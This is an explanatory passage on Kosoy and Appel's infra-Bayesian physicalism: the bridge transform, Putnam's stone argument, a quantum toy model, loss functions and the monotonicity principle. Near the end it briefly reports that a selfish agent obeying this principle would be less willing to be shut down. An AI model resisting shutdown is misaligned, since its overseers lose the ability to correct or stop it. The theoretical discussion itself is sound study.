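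Proposition 2.6 gives the general result that the program may be unrealized with probability at most 1 minus the total variation distance between the two distributions. That distance is 1 minus their overlap, which is the sum of the smaller of the two probabilities for each outcome. In this example the distance is 0.5. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part I*, the first of the theory's two proof posts, derives the limit by the same two steps. It finds a contribution that reaches the overlap, then uses constant functions to keep every other contribution below it. The distance is 1 in case (a), so the limit is 0, and the distance is 0 in case (b), so the limit is 1.

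The noisy lamp behaves like a machine that tosses a fair coin. On heads, it ignores the program and lights with probability 0.4. On tails, it lights if and only if the program returned 0. It therefore lights with probability 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 on output 0 and 0.2 on output 1, as in the table. By Proposition 2.5, no machine with these odds can ignore the program more than half the time.

If the probability of a lit lamp on output 0 falls gradually from 0.7 to 0.2, the limit rises gradually from 0.5 to 1. Kosoy and Appel prove that the transform is always continuous when the sets are finite. With infinitely many physical states, it can jump. For example, suppose a pointer on a continuous scale stays at zero if the program returns 0 and moves by a distance d if it returns 1. As long as d is greater than zero, the pointer's position gives the output exactly, so the program runs, but when d reaches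 zero, the program may suddenly not be running.

**(d) The belief is precise.** The lamp is connected to the timer again, and the program computes a binary digit of pi too far out for anyone to reach. But this time the agent gives each output a probability of 0.5, so Θ contains a single probability distribution and the contributions below it. No member of Θ gives either output more than 0.5.

Let ω be any element of Br(Θ) with a total mass of 1. The function that leaves both outputs unchanged shows that ω must have exactly 0.5 on each output. Suppose a mass m on output 1 has α = {0, 1}. The function that sends both outputs to 0 moves m to output 0, bringing the total there to 0.5 + m, which exceeds 0.5 unless m is zero. The same argument with the outputs exchanged shows that no mass on output 0 has α = {0, 1}. Every complete probability distribution in Br(Θ) therefore has the universe computing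 the digit, even though nothing physical depends on the digit.

Some incomplete contributions still pass every function, such as one that has 0.5 on output 0 and α = {0, 1} and nothing elsewhere. So Kosoy says only that "more or less" all programs are always running when beliefs are precise. If the program computes a decimal digit and the agent gives each value one chance in ten, at most 0.1 of the mass can pass with all ten values open, and none can if the agent is certain of the answer. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives the example of 7 × 9, which the agent cannot know to be 63 unless something in the universe has computed it.

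Cases (b) and (d) have the same lamp and the same timer. They differ only in what the agent believes about arithmetic. In (b), the agent's beliefs allow the program to return 0 for certain and also allow it to return 1 for certain, so exchanging one output for the other leads from one possibility to another. In (d), the odds on the outputs are fixed, and any such exchange upsets them. The test is meant to detect whether physics would change with the output, but a precise belief makes the test fail whatever physics does. This is why Kosoy holds that the theory really needs imprecise beliefs, and that one must have Knightian uncertainty about a program's result before it makes sense to ask whether the universe is running it. (Precise beliefs also spoil the theory's counterfactuals.)

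A Bayesian could make the comparison from a precise belief that gives every computational universe some probability. An agent that gives each output 0.5 can work out the lamp's odds given output 0 and given output 1, then measure how far they overlap. But this method ignores the odds of the outputs themselves, which amounts to replacing the agent's belief about arithmetic with total uncertainty, as in cases (b) and (c). It also fails for outputs that the agent considers impossible, because the lamp has no odds given that 7 × 9 is 42.

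An agent can make the other kind of mistake, in which a running program appears idle, by averaging its hypotheses too early. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.5 to the wiring in case (a) and 0.5 to the reverse wiring, in which the lamp is lit if the program returns 1. On either wiring the lamp records the output, so the program runs. But if the agent first merges the two hypotheses into one belief about the lamp, the lamp is equally likely to be lit on either output, and the transform allows the program to be idle. Kosoy and Appel therefore apply the transform to each hypothesis separately, drop the physical states, and then average the results, weighted by the hypotheses' prior probabilities. They prove that merging the hypotheses first would give the same result if each physical state also showed which hypothesis it belongs to.

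### Why the transform never rules a program out

In case (a), the transform implies that the program runs. It never implies that a program does not run, because of condition 2. Suppose α contains only the true computational universe y. A function s either leaves y alone, which changes nothing, or moves it out of α, so that the deletion removes the mass. Either way, what remains is part of something that Θ already contains. So for every hypothesis, the transform allows that physics settles the output of every program.

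Proposition 2.4 covers the sets in between. If Br(Θ) contains a contribution, it also contains any contribution obtained by moving mass from a set α to a smaller set that still includes y. A smaller α makes condition 2 easier to satisfy, because more exchanges lead outside α and end in deletion. The transform therefore sets an upper limit, but no lower limit, on how much physics leaves open. For the noisy lamp, the probability that the program is idle may be anything from 0 to 0.5.

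Kosoy and Appel argue that even a better definition might not give an exact answer, because any description of the physical world may leave something out. The noisy lamp could be the coin-tossing machine, which consults the program half the time. It could also be a lamp with a hidden dial that the program's output always sets, to A if the output is 0 and to B if it is 1. The lamp is then lit with probability 0.7 at A and 0.2 at B. Someone who sees only the lamp can't tell the two machines apart, but in the second machine the program always runs, because the dial records its output. An agent that knows only the lamp's odds should allow for both.

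Proposition 2.10 makes this a requirement. Let Φ₂ be a finer set of physical states, Φ₁ a coarser one, and t a function that maps each fine state to its coarse state. For the lamp, t drops the dial. By the proposition, if we apply the bridge transform to the finer hypothesis and then drop the extra detail, every resulting contribution also belongs to the transform of the coarser hypothesis, so more detail can remove possibilities but never add any. The contribution in which the program certainly runs belongs to the transform for the machine with the dial, so it must also belong to the transform for the lamp alone.

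The same argument works for any hypothesis. We can add to every physical state an invisible inscription listing the correct output of every program in R. Erasing the inscription gives back the original hypothesis, so the inscribed version is one of its finer descriptions. By Proposition 2.7, α can contain only the true computational universe in the inscribed version, so the original hypothesis must allow this too. A definition that could certify that a program is idle would violate Proposition 2.10, because it would exclude something a finer description might reveal.

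Suppose a finer description adds the position of a speck of dust on the lamp, and the odds of each position depend only on whether the lamp is lit. The position then gives no new information about the program. Proposition 2.11 shows that adding such details leaves the beliefs about Γ and α unchanged. Extra detail can matter only if it depends on the program in some way that the coarser state does not already capture.

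A sufficiently detailed hypothesis can establish for the donor that the universe is running the boy's healthy life, but no hypothesis can rule out that the universe is also running his illness in some structure too small for that hypothesis to describe. Kosoy and Appel derive the controversial monotonicity principle from this asymmetry. The principle requires that an agent's loss never rise when more programs run.

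*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* avoids the requirement by changing the transform. It calls the original the liberal bridge transform and defines a conservative one, which starts from only the members of Br(Θ) whose mass can't be moved to any larger α. The conservative transform then applies the functions s to these members, takes all weighted averages and limits, and adds the smaller contributions. For the lamp on the timer in case (b), it leaves only α = {0, 1}, so it does certify that the program isn't running.

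The drawback of the conservative transform is that learning can add possibilities. Suppose the agent in case (b) finds out, by pure reasoning, that the program returns 1. Its new belief is a subset of its old one, so the new liberal transform is a subset of the old liberal transform (Proposition 2.9). But the conservative transform now gives α = {1}, which it excluded when the agent knew less. Ogren gives essentially this counterexample in a footnote.

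Kosoy and Appel considered a similar shortcut in 2021 but rejected it because it conflicts with Propositions 2.9 and 2.10 and they expected this to harm the agent's ability to learn, though they did not prove that it would. Kosoy later supplied the mathematics for the conservative transform. Its effect on learning is still unknown, since physicalist agents lack a learning theory, which Ogren names as the largest remaining gap.

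## Is it a fact which programs a universe runs?

Kosoy and Appel's loss function depends on the manifest facts, so their agent has nothing to minimise unless there is a fact about which programs a universe runs. Dai's agent doesn't need such a fact for the programs on its list, which run because the programmer put them there. But it does need one if U depends on what happens inside a program. If the donor were Dai's agent, U would have to separate the histories of P that contain the boy's healthy life from those that don't, and two people could agree on every step of a history but disagree about whether it contains that life.

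### The stone on the windowsill

Some philosophers have argued that nothing could settle such a disagreement. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object carries out every computation that takes no input and has finitely many states. A stone warming on a windowsill, for example, is never in exactly the same state twice, so over four minutes it passes through four different states. A program that starts from 1 and doubles three times gives 1, 2, 4 and 8. If we let the stone's first state stand for 1, its second for 2, its third for 4 and its fourth for 8, the stone has gone through the program's steps in the right order. If we matched the states to steps differently, the same four minutes would be four steps of a chess program.

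John Searle argued in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He concluded that computation is not part of physics and that observers assign it to objects.

If Putnam and Searle are right, it makes no sense to care about computations, because the universe would run both the boy's healthy life and his illness whatever the donor did. Dai's agent would have the same problem. Even a program that only counts up from 0 never repeats a step, so its history would contain the boy under a suitable dictionary.

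David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that an object carries out a program only if it would also have behaved correctly in other circumstances. A calculator running a doubling program would go from 3 to 6, 12 and 24. Putnam's dictionary has no entry for 3, so it doesn't specify what the stone would have done if it had started there.

Chalmers saw that this requirement is too weak on its own. Suppose the stone has a scratch whose length never changes, and let a scratch of k units in minute t stand for k × 2^(t−1). A stone that starts from 3 then has a scratch of 3 units, and it goes through 3, 6, 12 and 24. Chalmers therefore also required the program's state to divide into components, such as the binary digits of a number, with each component corresponding to a separate part of the object. These parts must affect one another as the program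 specifies. In a calculator, changing one stored digit changes particular other digits at the next step, while the stone has no parts that work this way. On Chalmers's account, an object's causal structure determines which computations it carries out. Every object carries out some, but very few carry out any given complicated one.

### Varying the arithmetic

The bridge transform is also a counterfactual test, but Kosoy and Appel keep the physical state fixed and change what the program returns, whereas Chalmers changes the stone's state and keeps arithmetic fixed. If the doubling program returned 9 instead of 8, the agent's beliefs about the stone would be the same, so the program may not be running there. The agent's beliefs about a calculator's display would change, so the program is running on the calculator. Nobody has to supply the dictionary from physical states to numbers that Putnam's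 argument depends on.

The transform keeps a weak form of Putnam's conclusion. It never rules a program out, so it allows that a universe containing only the stone runs the boy's whole life. But Putnam held that the stone does run every program of his simple kind, whereas Kosoy and Appel's agent only fails to rule this out, and it can still be certain about the calculator.

Putnam's trick can also return through the choice of physical states. Φ may be any finite set, and nothing in the definition restricts what its elements describe. Suppose the stone is at 20 degrees whatever the program returns, but a hypothesis describes it by a "warmth number", the temperature plus the program's output. The warmth number is 28 if the program returns 8 and 29 if it returns 9. Proposition 2.7 excludes from α every output incompatible with the physical state, so the program certainly runs under this hypothesis,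 even though only the description of the stone has changed.

The transform can't exclude this hypothesis, but a prior that favours short descriptions gives it less weight, because its description has to include the program's text. The penalty is large for a program as long as the boy's life and small for one that doubles a number. Kosoy and Appel list finding a natural prior of this kind for physicalist hypotheses as an open problem, so their answer to Putnam depends partly on a prior that nobody has yet defined.

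The answer also depends on which facts the agent counts as mathematical. Suppose two programs, A and B, each output 0 or 1, and a lamp is lit exactly when their outputs match. The lamp is lit, but the agent doesn't know either output.

- If the agent treats both outputs as mathematics, α = {00, 11}. The physical facts show that the outputs agree, and neither program counts as running.
- If it treats B's output as part of the physical state, the state fixes A's output, so A runs.
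- If it leaves B out altogether, the lamp tells it nothing about A, and A may be idle.

Proposition 2.16 relates the three results. If the agent takes the first α and keeps only the members with B's true output, it gets an answer about A at least as definite as the second, which is at least as definite as the third. So the exact records fit together, but the answer to "does A run?" depends on where the agent draws the line. But by Proposition 2.15, adding programs whose outputs follow from those already in R leaves the result unchanged.

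### Facts that a hypothesis takes for granted

Suppose a universe has only one possible state, an empty box. One agent's hypothesis leaves open whether 1,009 is prime, so the transform allows that the program testing this has not run. A second agent's hypothesis describes the same box and adds that 1,009 is prime. By Proposition 2.7, 1,009 must then be prime in every member of α, so the program has certainly run. The agents differ only in their knowledge of arithmetic. Manifest facts therefore look subjective, which is awkward for a theory meant to avoid privileging the observer.

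Kosoy and Appel raise this difficulty themselves and answer that the second agent is also part of the physical universe. Once it has learned that 1,009 is prime, the agent contains a record of that fact, so the box was not the whole universe. And if the first agent knows that the second is a rational physicalist, it must accept that the fact is manifest if the second agent learns that hypothesis. They conclude only that manifest facts are "possibly" objective in some sense, and they leave to later work any theorem showing that physicalist agents would agree. They also connect the question to AI alignment, because an AI system and its user should minimise the same loss.

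The answer works for true facts that an agent learns, and it doesn't matter when the agent learns them, because each element of Φ is a whole history of the universe. But an agent's prior also contains hypotheses whose claims it has not learned, and the agent applies the transform to each of them. If a hypothesis with weight 0.3 includes the claim that some huge number is prime, the primality test counts as run under that hypothesis, even though no one has checked.

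Another gap appears when an agent doesn't know a fact but has a precise belief about it. In the case of the timer-driven lamp, a precise belief about an unreachable digit of pi made the digit count as computed, though no memory anywhere holds it. Requiring Knightian uncertainty avoids this, but that is a rule about how agents should form beliefs, so whether the digit has been computed still depends on the agent that asks.

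One result in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* makes the dependence on belief less worrying. Knowing something about a computation's output does not make the whole output manifest. For example, an agent may work out that a long multiplication ends in 3 without doing the rest of it. Members of α must then agree on the last digit, but they may still differ on the others.

The second result, Proposition 4, concerns physical events that depend on mathematics. Suppose a laboratory runs a long simulation exactly when a certain number is prime. The manifest facts then show whether the number is prime, because they include whether the simulation runs. If α contained both a computational universe in which the number is prime and one in which it isn't, we could exchange one for the other without changing α. The simulation would then run although the number was not prime, or fail to run although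 it was, which the hypothesis rules out. The universe must therefore be running the primality test too. This matches the ordinary idea that a laboratory can't act on the answer unless something has worked it out. If a program has more than two possible results, the same argument shows only that the universe has at least partly computed it.

### Two wirings of one lamp

An agent can also fail to detect a running program if it merges its hypotheses too early, as with the lamp that might be wired in either of two ways. Kosoy and Appel's example uses a physical bit instead of the lamp. The bit equals the program's output under the first hypothesis and the opposite under the second, and the agent has total uncertainty about the output.

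If we mix the two hypotheses evenly before applying the transform, the mixture contains a distribution in which the output is 0 and another in which it is 1, with the bit equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both. One candidate ω has output 0, α = {0, 1}, and a mass of 0.5 on each value of the bit. The function that sends both outputs to 1 turns the first distribution into the second, which is also in the mixture. The other functions give distributions in the mixture too, so ω passes and the program may be idle with probability 1.

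Encryption works in the same way. If a sender uses a random key to decide whether to flip each bit of a message, the coded text reveals nothing about the message without the key and all of it with the key. In the mixture, the agent has the bit but no longer has the key.

Proposition 2.12 shows that averaging the two transforms always gives a subset of the transform of the average, so mixing first can add possibilities but never remove them. By Proposition 2.13, labelling each physical state with the hypothesis it came from prevents mixing from adding any. The example then has four states instead of two. A bit of 0 with the first label occurs only if the output is 0, so exchanging the outputs gives a pair that no member of the mixture allows, and the program certainly runs.

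The result depends on how the agent divides up its uncertainty. Another agent might hold a single hypothesis in which a fair coin decided the wiring long ago, and might leave the coin out of Φ. This hypothesis gives the output and the bit the same odds as the mixture does, so the second agent concludes that the program may be idle. The two agents do not contradict each other, because the first is certain that the program runs and the second is unsure. If the second agent adds the coin to its description, it becomes certain too. Whether the program is running then looks like a fact that coarse descriptions leave undecided. But the definition does not specify which description is fine enough, and a universe might have no finest one.

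### A universe without a single state

That problem is especially hard in quantum mechanics, which describes a system by a wavefunction. The Born rule turns the wavefunction into probabilities for the results of any possible measurement. But it gives no joint probabilities for measurements that nobody can make together, such as a particle's exact position and its exact momentum. The theory therefore gives no list of definite facts to use as Φ. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* instead uses the results of all possible measurements in a toy universe as Φ.

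The toy universe has an environment and an agent, which consists of a policy and a memory tape. At each step the agent measures the environment, writes the result and its action on the tape, and then acts. The agent and the environment together evolve by the ordinary quantum law, so the wavefunction never collapses to a single result. Γ is the set of policies the agent might follow. A physical state gives a result for every measurement that anyone could make on the agent and the environment together at any time. The Born rule gives the probabilities of each measurement's results separately, and the hypothesis doesn't restrict how the results of different measurements are correlated.

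The bridge transform then gives a belief about which copies of the agent the universe runs, where each copy has seen a different series of results. The construction starts with finite sets of measurements. A larger set is a finer description and can only remove possibilities, so the final belief keeps only the possibilities that no finite set removes. This works even though there is no finest description, at least when we can say what all the descriptions are.

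Since the transform never excludes a running program, the highest probability that some copy sees a given event is always 1. The highest probability that no copy sees it, u, is more informative. On the Copenhagen interpretation, each observation collapses the wavefunction to a single result, so an event of probability p goes unseen with probability 1 − p. In the toy universe, u is at most 1 − p and at least 1 − √(2p − p²). For an event with a one-in-a-million chance, u is above 0.998, and for an event with probability 0.99, it is at most 0.01. The two interpretations nearly agree about very rare and very likely events, but they can differ a lot in between. At p = 0.5, the limits on u are about 0.13 and 0.5.

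A single qubit, the smallest quantum system, is enough to show the difference. Suppose the agent measures a qubit that gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, and then takes one of two actions. Under the Copenhagen interpretation, the agent fails to see 0 half the time. But a joint measurement of the agent and the qubit can give "yes" with probability 2/3 under the agent's actual policy, and never under a policy that would act differently after seeing 0. The outcome distributions under the two policies therefore overlap by at most 1/3, so the copy of the agent that sees 0 is missing with probability at most 1/3. By symmetry, the same limit applies to the copy that sees 1, so the universe runs both copies with probability at least 1/3.

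*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* therefore describes the result as a form of the many-worlds interpretation, in which different outcomes occur in different branches of the universe. Before the details were worked out, Kosoy had expected that many-worlds would turn out false and that agents would split only in strange thought experiments. She later wrote that several copies of an agent can coexist, but that the universe runs only some of the branches, with definite probabilities. Unlike either older interpretation, the construction also allows a copy to exist for a while and have no successor, because the probability that no copy sees a given sequence of early outcomes can be lower than the probability that no copy sees any continuation of it.

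The other main result concerns an agent that incurs a loss at every step and can reach any situation from any other. Over a long enough time, the lowest average loss it can achieve is the same as on the Copenhagen interpretation. If the first measurement instead traps the agent permanently, the toy universe gives a lower expected loss than Copenhagen does, because it typically gives more weight to the better branches.

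The theory gives clearer advice than Copenhagen in the Wigner's friend puzzle. A friend inside a sealed laboratory measures a particle, and Wigner then measures the whole laboratory. If the friend always takes the same action and the laboratory evolves by the ordinary quantum law, Wigner is certain to get one particular result. A friend who believes that her measurement collapsed the wavefunction would expect him to get it only half the time. When Γ includes both the friend's and Wigner's policies, the transform makes it certain that Wigner sees the predicted result, so the friend should expect that result when she plans. This is a worked example, and nobody has yet proved that observers agree in every such case.

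The toy model separates the agent from its environment at the start, although the theory is meant to do without that boundary. Its only computations are the agent's own decisions, and the quantum law depends on the agent's policy only by stipulation. A realistic version would need to explain how the agent arose in the universe, and nobody has formalised such an account. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* also expresses doubt about the bridge transform itself. The transform's test allows every function from Γ to Γ, including ones that scramble the outputs of many unrelated programs at once, which seems somewhat unnatural when Γ consists of assignments of outputs to programs. Kosoy adds that someone should recheck the results with the non-monotonic version of the theory.

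### A consistent answer or a solution

A theory may answer hard cases consistently and still not remove the original confusion. In an online discussion about unbounded utility functions, a commenter told Kosoy that infra-Bayesian physicalism looked like a plausible guess but not yet a solution. He had questions such as whether logic or physics comes first, and whether he switches to a different algorithm when he drinks alcohol. He could see how the formalism might produce consistent answers, but not how to get to it from his own intuitions about when a physical process reflects a logical procedure. He compared this to telling someone confused about morality the correct theory without showing them where their reasoning went wrong. He also thought taking the theory seriously would mean believing that the universe contains an assignment of outputs to programs in addition to its physical state.

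Kosoy replied that she judges philosophical claims by other standards. She asks whether one can build an elegant and coherent mathematical theory around a claim, whether it meets reasonable requirements, and whether it fits other theories we trust. If it fails a compelling requirement, she asks for a proof that nothing could meet that requirement. She agreed that explaining our intuitions gives useful evidence, but said the messy details of human psychology make that evidence noisy.

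The theory does fairly well by her standards. For example, most people would want a definition that can establish that a program is idle, and the argument from Proposition 2.10 shows why the transform can't do this. The worry about an extra assignment of outputs also seems answerable, since the correct assignment consists only of ordinary mathematical facts, such as 7 × 9 = 63.

The question about alcohol is harder. An agent that knew enough physics could include both the sober man's program and the drunk man's program in R and find that the universe runs them at different times. The transform would not show whether the two programs are the same person, or which one the man should regard as himself. Kosoy and Appel's theory starts from a list of exactly specified programs, but the commenter was asking how to get from a person to such a program.

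## Valuing the computations that the universe runs

Kosoy and Appel write their agent's loss as L(y, α), where y is the true computational universe and α, the manifest facts, is the set of computational universes consistent with the physical state.

Suppose the list contains a single program. It simulates the whole life of the donor's boy and returns 0 if the life goes well and 1 if he spends it in constant pain. L then consists of four numbers, and the donor might choose these:

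| | The universe runs the life | The universe doesn't run it |
|---|---|---|
| The program returns 0 | L(0, {0}) = 0 | L(0, {0, 1}) = 5 |
| The program returns 1 | L(1, {1}) = 10 | L(1, {0, 1}) = 5 |

In the right-hand column nobody lives the boy's life, although there is still a fact about how it would have gone. The donor doesn't care about that fact, so both entries are 5. She prefers a good life to no life, and no life to a life of pain. These are ordinary preferences, but an agent in the 2021 theory can't act on them because of a property of the bridge transform.

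The loss function can be defined on the pairs (y, α) because they are the same under every hypothesis, and the bridge transform gives a belief about them whatever the hypothesis's set Φ of physical states is. A loss function on physical states would not work, because Φ differs between hypotheses. It would need a map from each Φ to a fixed list of valued things, such as paperclips, and that map would be another bridge rule. Once a hypothesis includes a translation from particles to paperclips, adding a law that the fine-structure constant doubles if all the paperclips are red makes it only slightly longer.

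Someone still has to turn a preference about comfort or diamonds into a function of y and α. Kosoy and Appel show how to do this for several kinds of agent.

### A selfish agent

A selfish agent cares only about its own experiences. Kosoy and Appel begin with an ordinary Cartesian loss, which assigns a number to each destiny, meaning a complete sequence of the agent's actions and observations up to a fixed final step. The agent's code takes the history so far and returns the next action. A history counts as experienced if the universe runs the code on it and on every earlier stage of it, so that all the members of α agree on what the agent does at each step. (There is also a condition that the agent's computer works correctly.)

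Definition 3.1 of their article then gives the physicalist loss:

L_phys(y, α) = min over experienced histories h of (max over destinies d that continue h of L(d)).

For each experienced history, the agent assumes the worst continuation, and it then takes the history with the lowest result. Suppose an agent can live for at most two days and loses 1 for each rainy day. If we ignore its actions, the losses are as follows:

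| What the universe runs | Loss |
|---|---|
| Sun, then sun | 0 |
| Sun, then rain | 1 |
| Sun, then nothing | 1 |
| Rain, then nothing | 2 |
| One copy that sees sun, then rain, and another that sees rain twice | 1 |

If the universe runs exactly one full life, the loss equals the Cartesian loss of that life. An agent that dies after the first day gets the loss it would have had if the second day were rainy, which is the worst possible outcome, so dying is never better than living on. In the last row, the best-off copy determines the loss, so the copy that sees rain twice has no effect on it.

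In the theory, a simulated sunny day counts the same as a real one. If some computer runs the agent's code on two days of simulated sunshine, the loss is 0, even if another copy of the agent is standing in the rain. Kosoy and Appel call the definition somewhat arbitrary. Kosoy later said that they could also have used a sum over programs, but chose the minimum because it seemed less extreme. A sum would give the rainy copy some weight, but that copy still couldn't count against the sunny one.

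### The boy, the gliders and the diamonds

Agents that care about other things need programs that represent those things. Kosoy told Filan that an agent with social preferences could care about programs that represent other people, or about one program that represents a whole society and the interactions within it.

Kosoy and Appel's construction for unobserved states fits the donor's case well. They add a program T that calculates the next state of the world from the present state, the agent's action and nature's choice. The state could be the boy's health, the action whether the donor pays, and nature's choice whether the clerk steals the money. A history counts only if the universe runs both the agent's code and T at every step. The donor sees the same receipts whether or not the clerk steals, but T runs on different inputs in the two cases, so her loss can differ.

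The next construction leaves the agent out. In Conway's Game of Life, each cell of a square grid is on or off, and its next state depends on its present state and those of its eight neighbours. A glider is a pattern of five cells that travels diagonally across the grid. Kosoy and Appel consider an agent that wants as many gliders as possible. Its loss assigns a number to each complete history of the grid.

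The universe may calculate only part of such a history, so the loss is defined using admissible pieces of it. An admissible piece consists of finitely many cells at particular times, together with their states. It must include every earlier cell that any of its cells depends on, and the update program must give the states in the piece according to every member of α. For example, a piece that contains one cell at step 2 must also contain 9 cells at step 1 and 25 at step 0, which makes 35 in all. As with the selfish agent, each piece is evaluated by the worst case for the rest of the grid, and the loss is then that of the piece with the best result.

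With gliders, it seems natural to treat simulations as real, since there is no original Game of Life for them to copy. But the definition makes gliders hard to count. The update program receives a patch of cells but not its position on the grid. If the universe has simulated one glider for 100 steps, there is an admissible piece that contains that glider a thousand times in widely separated places, because each place needs only the calculations that the universe has already done. An agent that counted gliders would therefore value one simulated glider as much as a million. Also, no program calculates the cells at step 0, so any gliders drawn there would count even in a universe that computes nothing. To value gliders sensibly, an agent would need a loss function that ignores the starting grid and doesn't reward repetition.

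For an agent that wants diamonds, the programs are simulations of physics. Diamond has to be defined within some theory. Kosoy and Appel mention defining it in classical physics by its physical and chemical properties, or in non-relativistic quantum mechanics by its molecular structure. The two definitions may agree in our universe and disagree in others, which Kosoy and Appel compare to Twin Earth, Putnam's imagined planet where the liquid that looks and behaves like water has a different chemical composition. They think that neither definition is the right one and that the agent's designer has to choose. A diamond history is then real if the universe runs the simulation that produces it. A theory that leaves some events undetermined can be treated with Knightian uncertainty, but Kosoy and Appel don't know how to handle a theory with irreducible chance.

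So this agent values a simulated diamond as much as one in the ground. It may even be less sure that the one in the ground counts, because nature does not follow non-relativistic quantum mechanics exactly. If the program computes positions to twenty digits and real carbon atoms agree with it only to eight, the atoms determine at most the first eight digits, so the universe has only partly run the program. A designer could avoid this by choosing programs with coarser outputs, such as whether a region contains diamond.

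Kosoy and Appel say that human preferences don't seem very different from the diamond-lover's. Most of what people value involves people and social interactions, so Kosoy and Appel imagine a loss function defined by a "theory of people" that our brains already contain. Such a theory would at least identify a loss function for the donor, but nobody has written one down.

These constructions exclude some preferences on principle. Filan asked whether an agent could want chairs if the universe is classical and sofas if it is quantum. Kosoy replied that in some sense it couldn't, because its loss doesn't depend on what the universe is made of.

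### How many copies?

The glider example suggests that the number of identical copies doesn't matter in the theory. The set α records which outputs physics determines, and these are the same whether there is one computer or ten identical ones. Kosoy argues that this is correct.

She asked Filan to imagine an AI program running on two servers in different rooms, which most people would call two copies. The servers could instead stand side by side in one room, or be a single machine that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors from cosmic rays, and it is unclear at what point two copies become one. The same problem arises with thicker wires, since nobody would say that doubling the copper in a computer doubles the number of programs. She concluded that there is no such thing as the number of copies, and that the universe either runs the program or doesn't.

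The argument shows that the number of copies is vague, but it doesn't quite show that the number is meaningless. Heaps exist even though nobody can say exactly how many grains make one. A defender of counting could say that two distant servers clearly make two copies and that the redundant machine is a borderline case. But an agent that multiplied its losses by the number of copies would need a rule for borderline cases too, and the rule would have to refer to wires, rooms and error correction. The point of using (y, α) was to avoid relying on such features of the physical state.

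Copies with different histories still count separately. A hypothesis may imply that the universe runs the agent both seeing a red room and seeing a green one, and an agent that sums over computations can value both. If two boys in distant galaxies live exactly the same life, the universe runs one life, but it runs two if one boy sneezes once more than the other. For an agent that adds up lives, that extra sneeze doubles the value, unless its loss function also accounts for how similar the lives are.

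A universe can also run one person's experience without running the experiences of the other people who appear in it. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives an example in a footnote, where a universe runs someone's experience of being kissed but not the experience of the person who seems to be kissing them. A donor who valued only the boy's impression of being loved would be satisfied even if the universe did not contain his mother.

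### Why more can't be worse

The bridge transform never rules out that a program is running, because a finer description might reveal it. As Kosoy told Filan, even a description in terms of quantum fields could leave out something smaller that encodes a great many suffering people. The agent judges by the worst case, which therefore includes these people whatever the agent does.

Proposition 3.1 in the 2021 article states this precisely. For any loss function L, let L_max(y, α) be the largest value of L(y, α′) among the sets α′ that contain y and lie within α. These sets represent situations with the same true outputs in which the universe settles at least as much as it does under α. The proposition implies that the agent's worst-case expected loss is the same under L and L_max.

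L and L_max have the same worst-case expected loss over the agent's belief. L is never larger than L_max, so its worst case can't be larger either. To show that it can't be smaller, take any contribution in the belief and move the mass on each (y, α) to the smaller set α′ where L is largest. The result still belongs to the belief, because the transform allows any such move, and its expected loss under L equals the original's expected loss under L_max.

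For the donor, L_max(1, {0, 1}) is 10, the larger of 5 and 10. If the boy's life would have been painful, her calculation gives the same loss whether or not he lives it. The other three entries in her table don't change. She specified that a life of pain is worse than no life, but the agent that uses her table acts as if she had no such preference.

L_max always satisfies the monotonicity principle, meaning that the loss never rises when the universe runs more programs. Kosoy and Appel conclude that one may as well require L to satisfy the principle from the start.

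Kosoy illustrates it with a selfish agent that has no memory and can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. If we ignore possible links between the two programs, the universe can run neither experience, only red, only green, or both. The principle then requires that

L(neither) ≥ L(red) ≥ L(both) and L(neither) ≥ L(green) ≥ L(both).

No outcome is worse than running neither or better than running both, but the agent may prefer either color to the other. Suppose it loves red rooms and hates green ones. If it sets L(red) = 0 and L(neither) = 10, then L(green) can be at most 10 and L(both) at most 0. So however much it hates green, it can at most be indifferent between a green room and nothing, and it can't prefer seeing only red to seeing red in one place and green in another. Where and when it sees the rooms makes no difference, because the loss function doesn't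 refer to space or time.

It follows that no world is worse than nothing. The worst outcome is the destruction of everything the agent cares about, and adding a world that has no contact with ours never makes things worse, however unpleasant that world is. For a selfish agent, death is the worst outcome and extra copies of itself never do harm. Kosoy and Appel point out that this would make such an agent less willing to be shut down. These comparisons all hold the true outputs y fixed. When y differs, the donor may still prefer an unlived life that would have gone well to a lived one full of pain, but Kosoy doubts that this matters much.

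### Four ways to respond

Most people can imagine a world so full of suffering that it would be better if it didn't exist. Kosoy and Appel agree that preferences against a world's existence seem coherent and that humans arguably have them. They offer four responses, ordered roughly from most to least plausible.

Perhaps perfect physicalists must obey the principle and humans are not perfect physicalists. Evolution had no reason to make us physicalists, and people took many centuries to stop seeing the human mind as metaphysically special. On this view we need a theory of Cartesian agents that live in a physicalist universe. Such an agent might add to its physics a "theory of epiphenomena" that predicts which of several copies it will find itself to be. An agent that expected to be one particular copy could dread that copy's future, and the existence of luckier copies wouldn't console it.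 This may describe people accurately, but it doesn't help someone who accepts the arguments for physicalism and still thinks that some worlds are worse than nothing.

Another possibility is that the mathematics is flawed. Keeping only the largest sets α would remove the principle, but Kosoy and Appel rejected this shortcut because they feared it would harm the agent's ability to learn.

The third response is that an agent can't be certain what follows death, because it has never died before. If its prior is not dogmatic, it gives some weight to outcomes in which its apparent death isn't the end, which makes death look better than the worst case. Suppose nonexistence has a loss of 10, a life of illness has a loss of 9, and the agent gives a probability of 0.2 to an afterlife with a loss of 0. The expected loss of death is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the agent prefers death to the illness. Kosoy and Appel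 suggest that preferences for death over suffering might be reinterpreted as a prior that leans towards not believing in death, and that similar reasoning applies to agents that aren't selfish. This reproduces the choice but changes the reason for it. Someone who wants to stop suffering and expects nothing afterwards would not recognise this as her reason. It also implies that an argument against the afterlife ought to change her mind, which seems wrong.

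Finally, we could accept the principle as correct advice, and regard our belief that some worlds are worse than nothing as a mistake.

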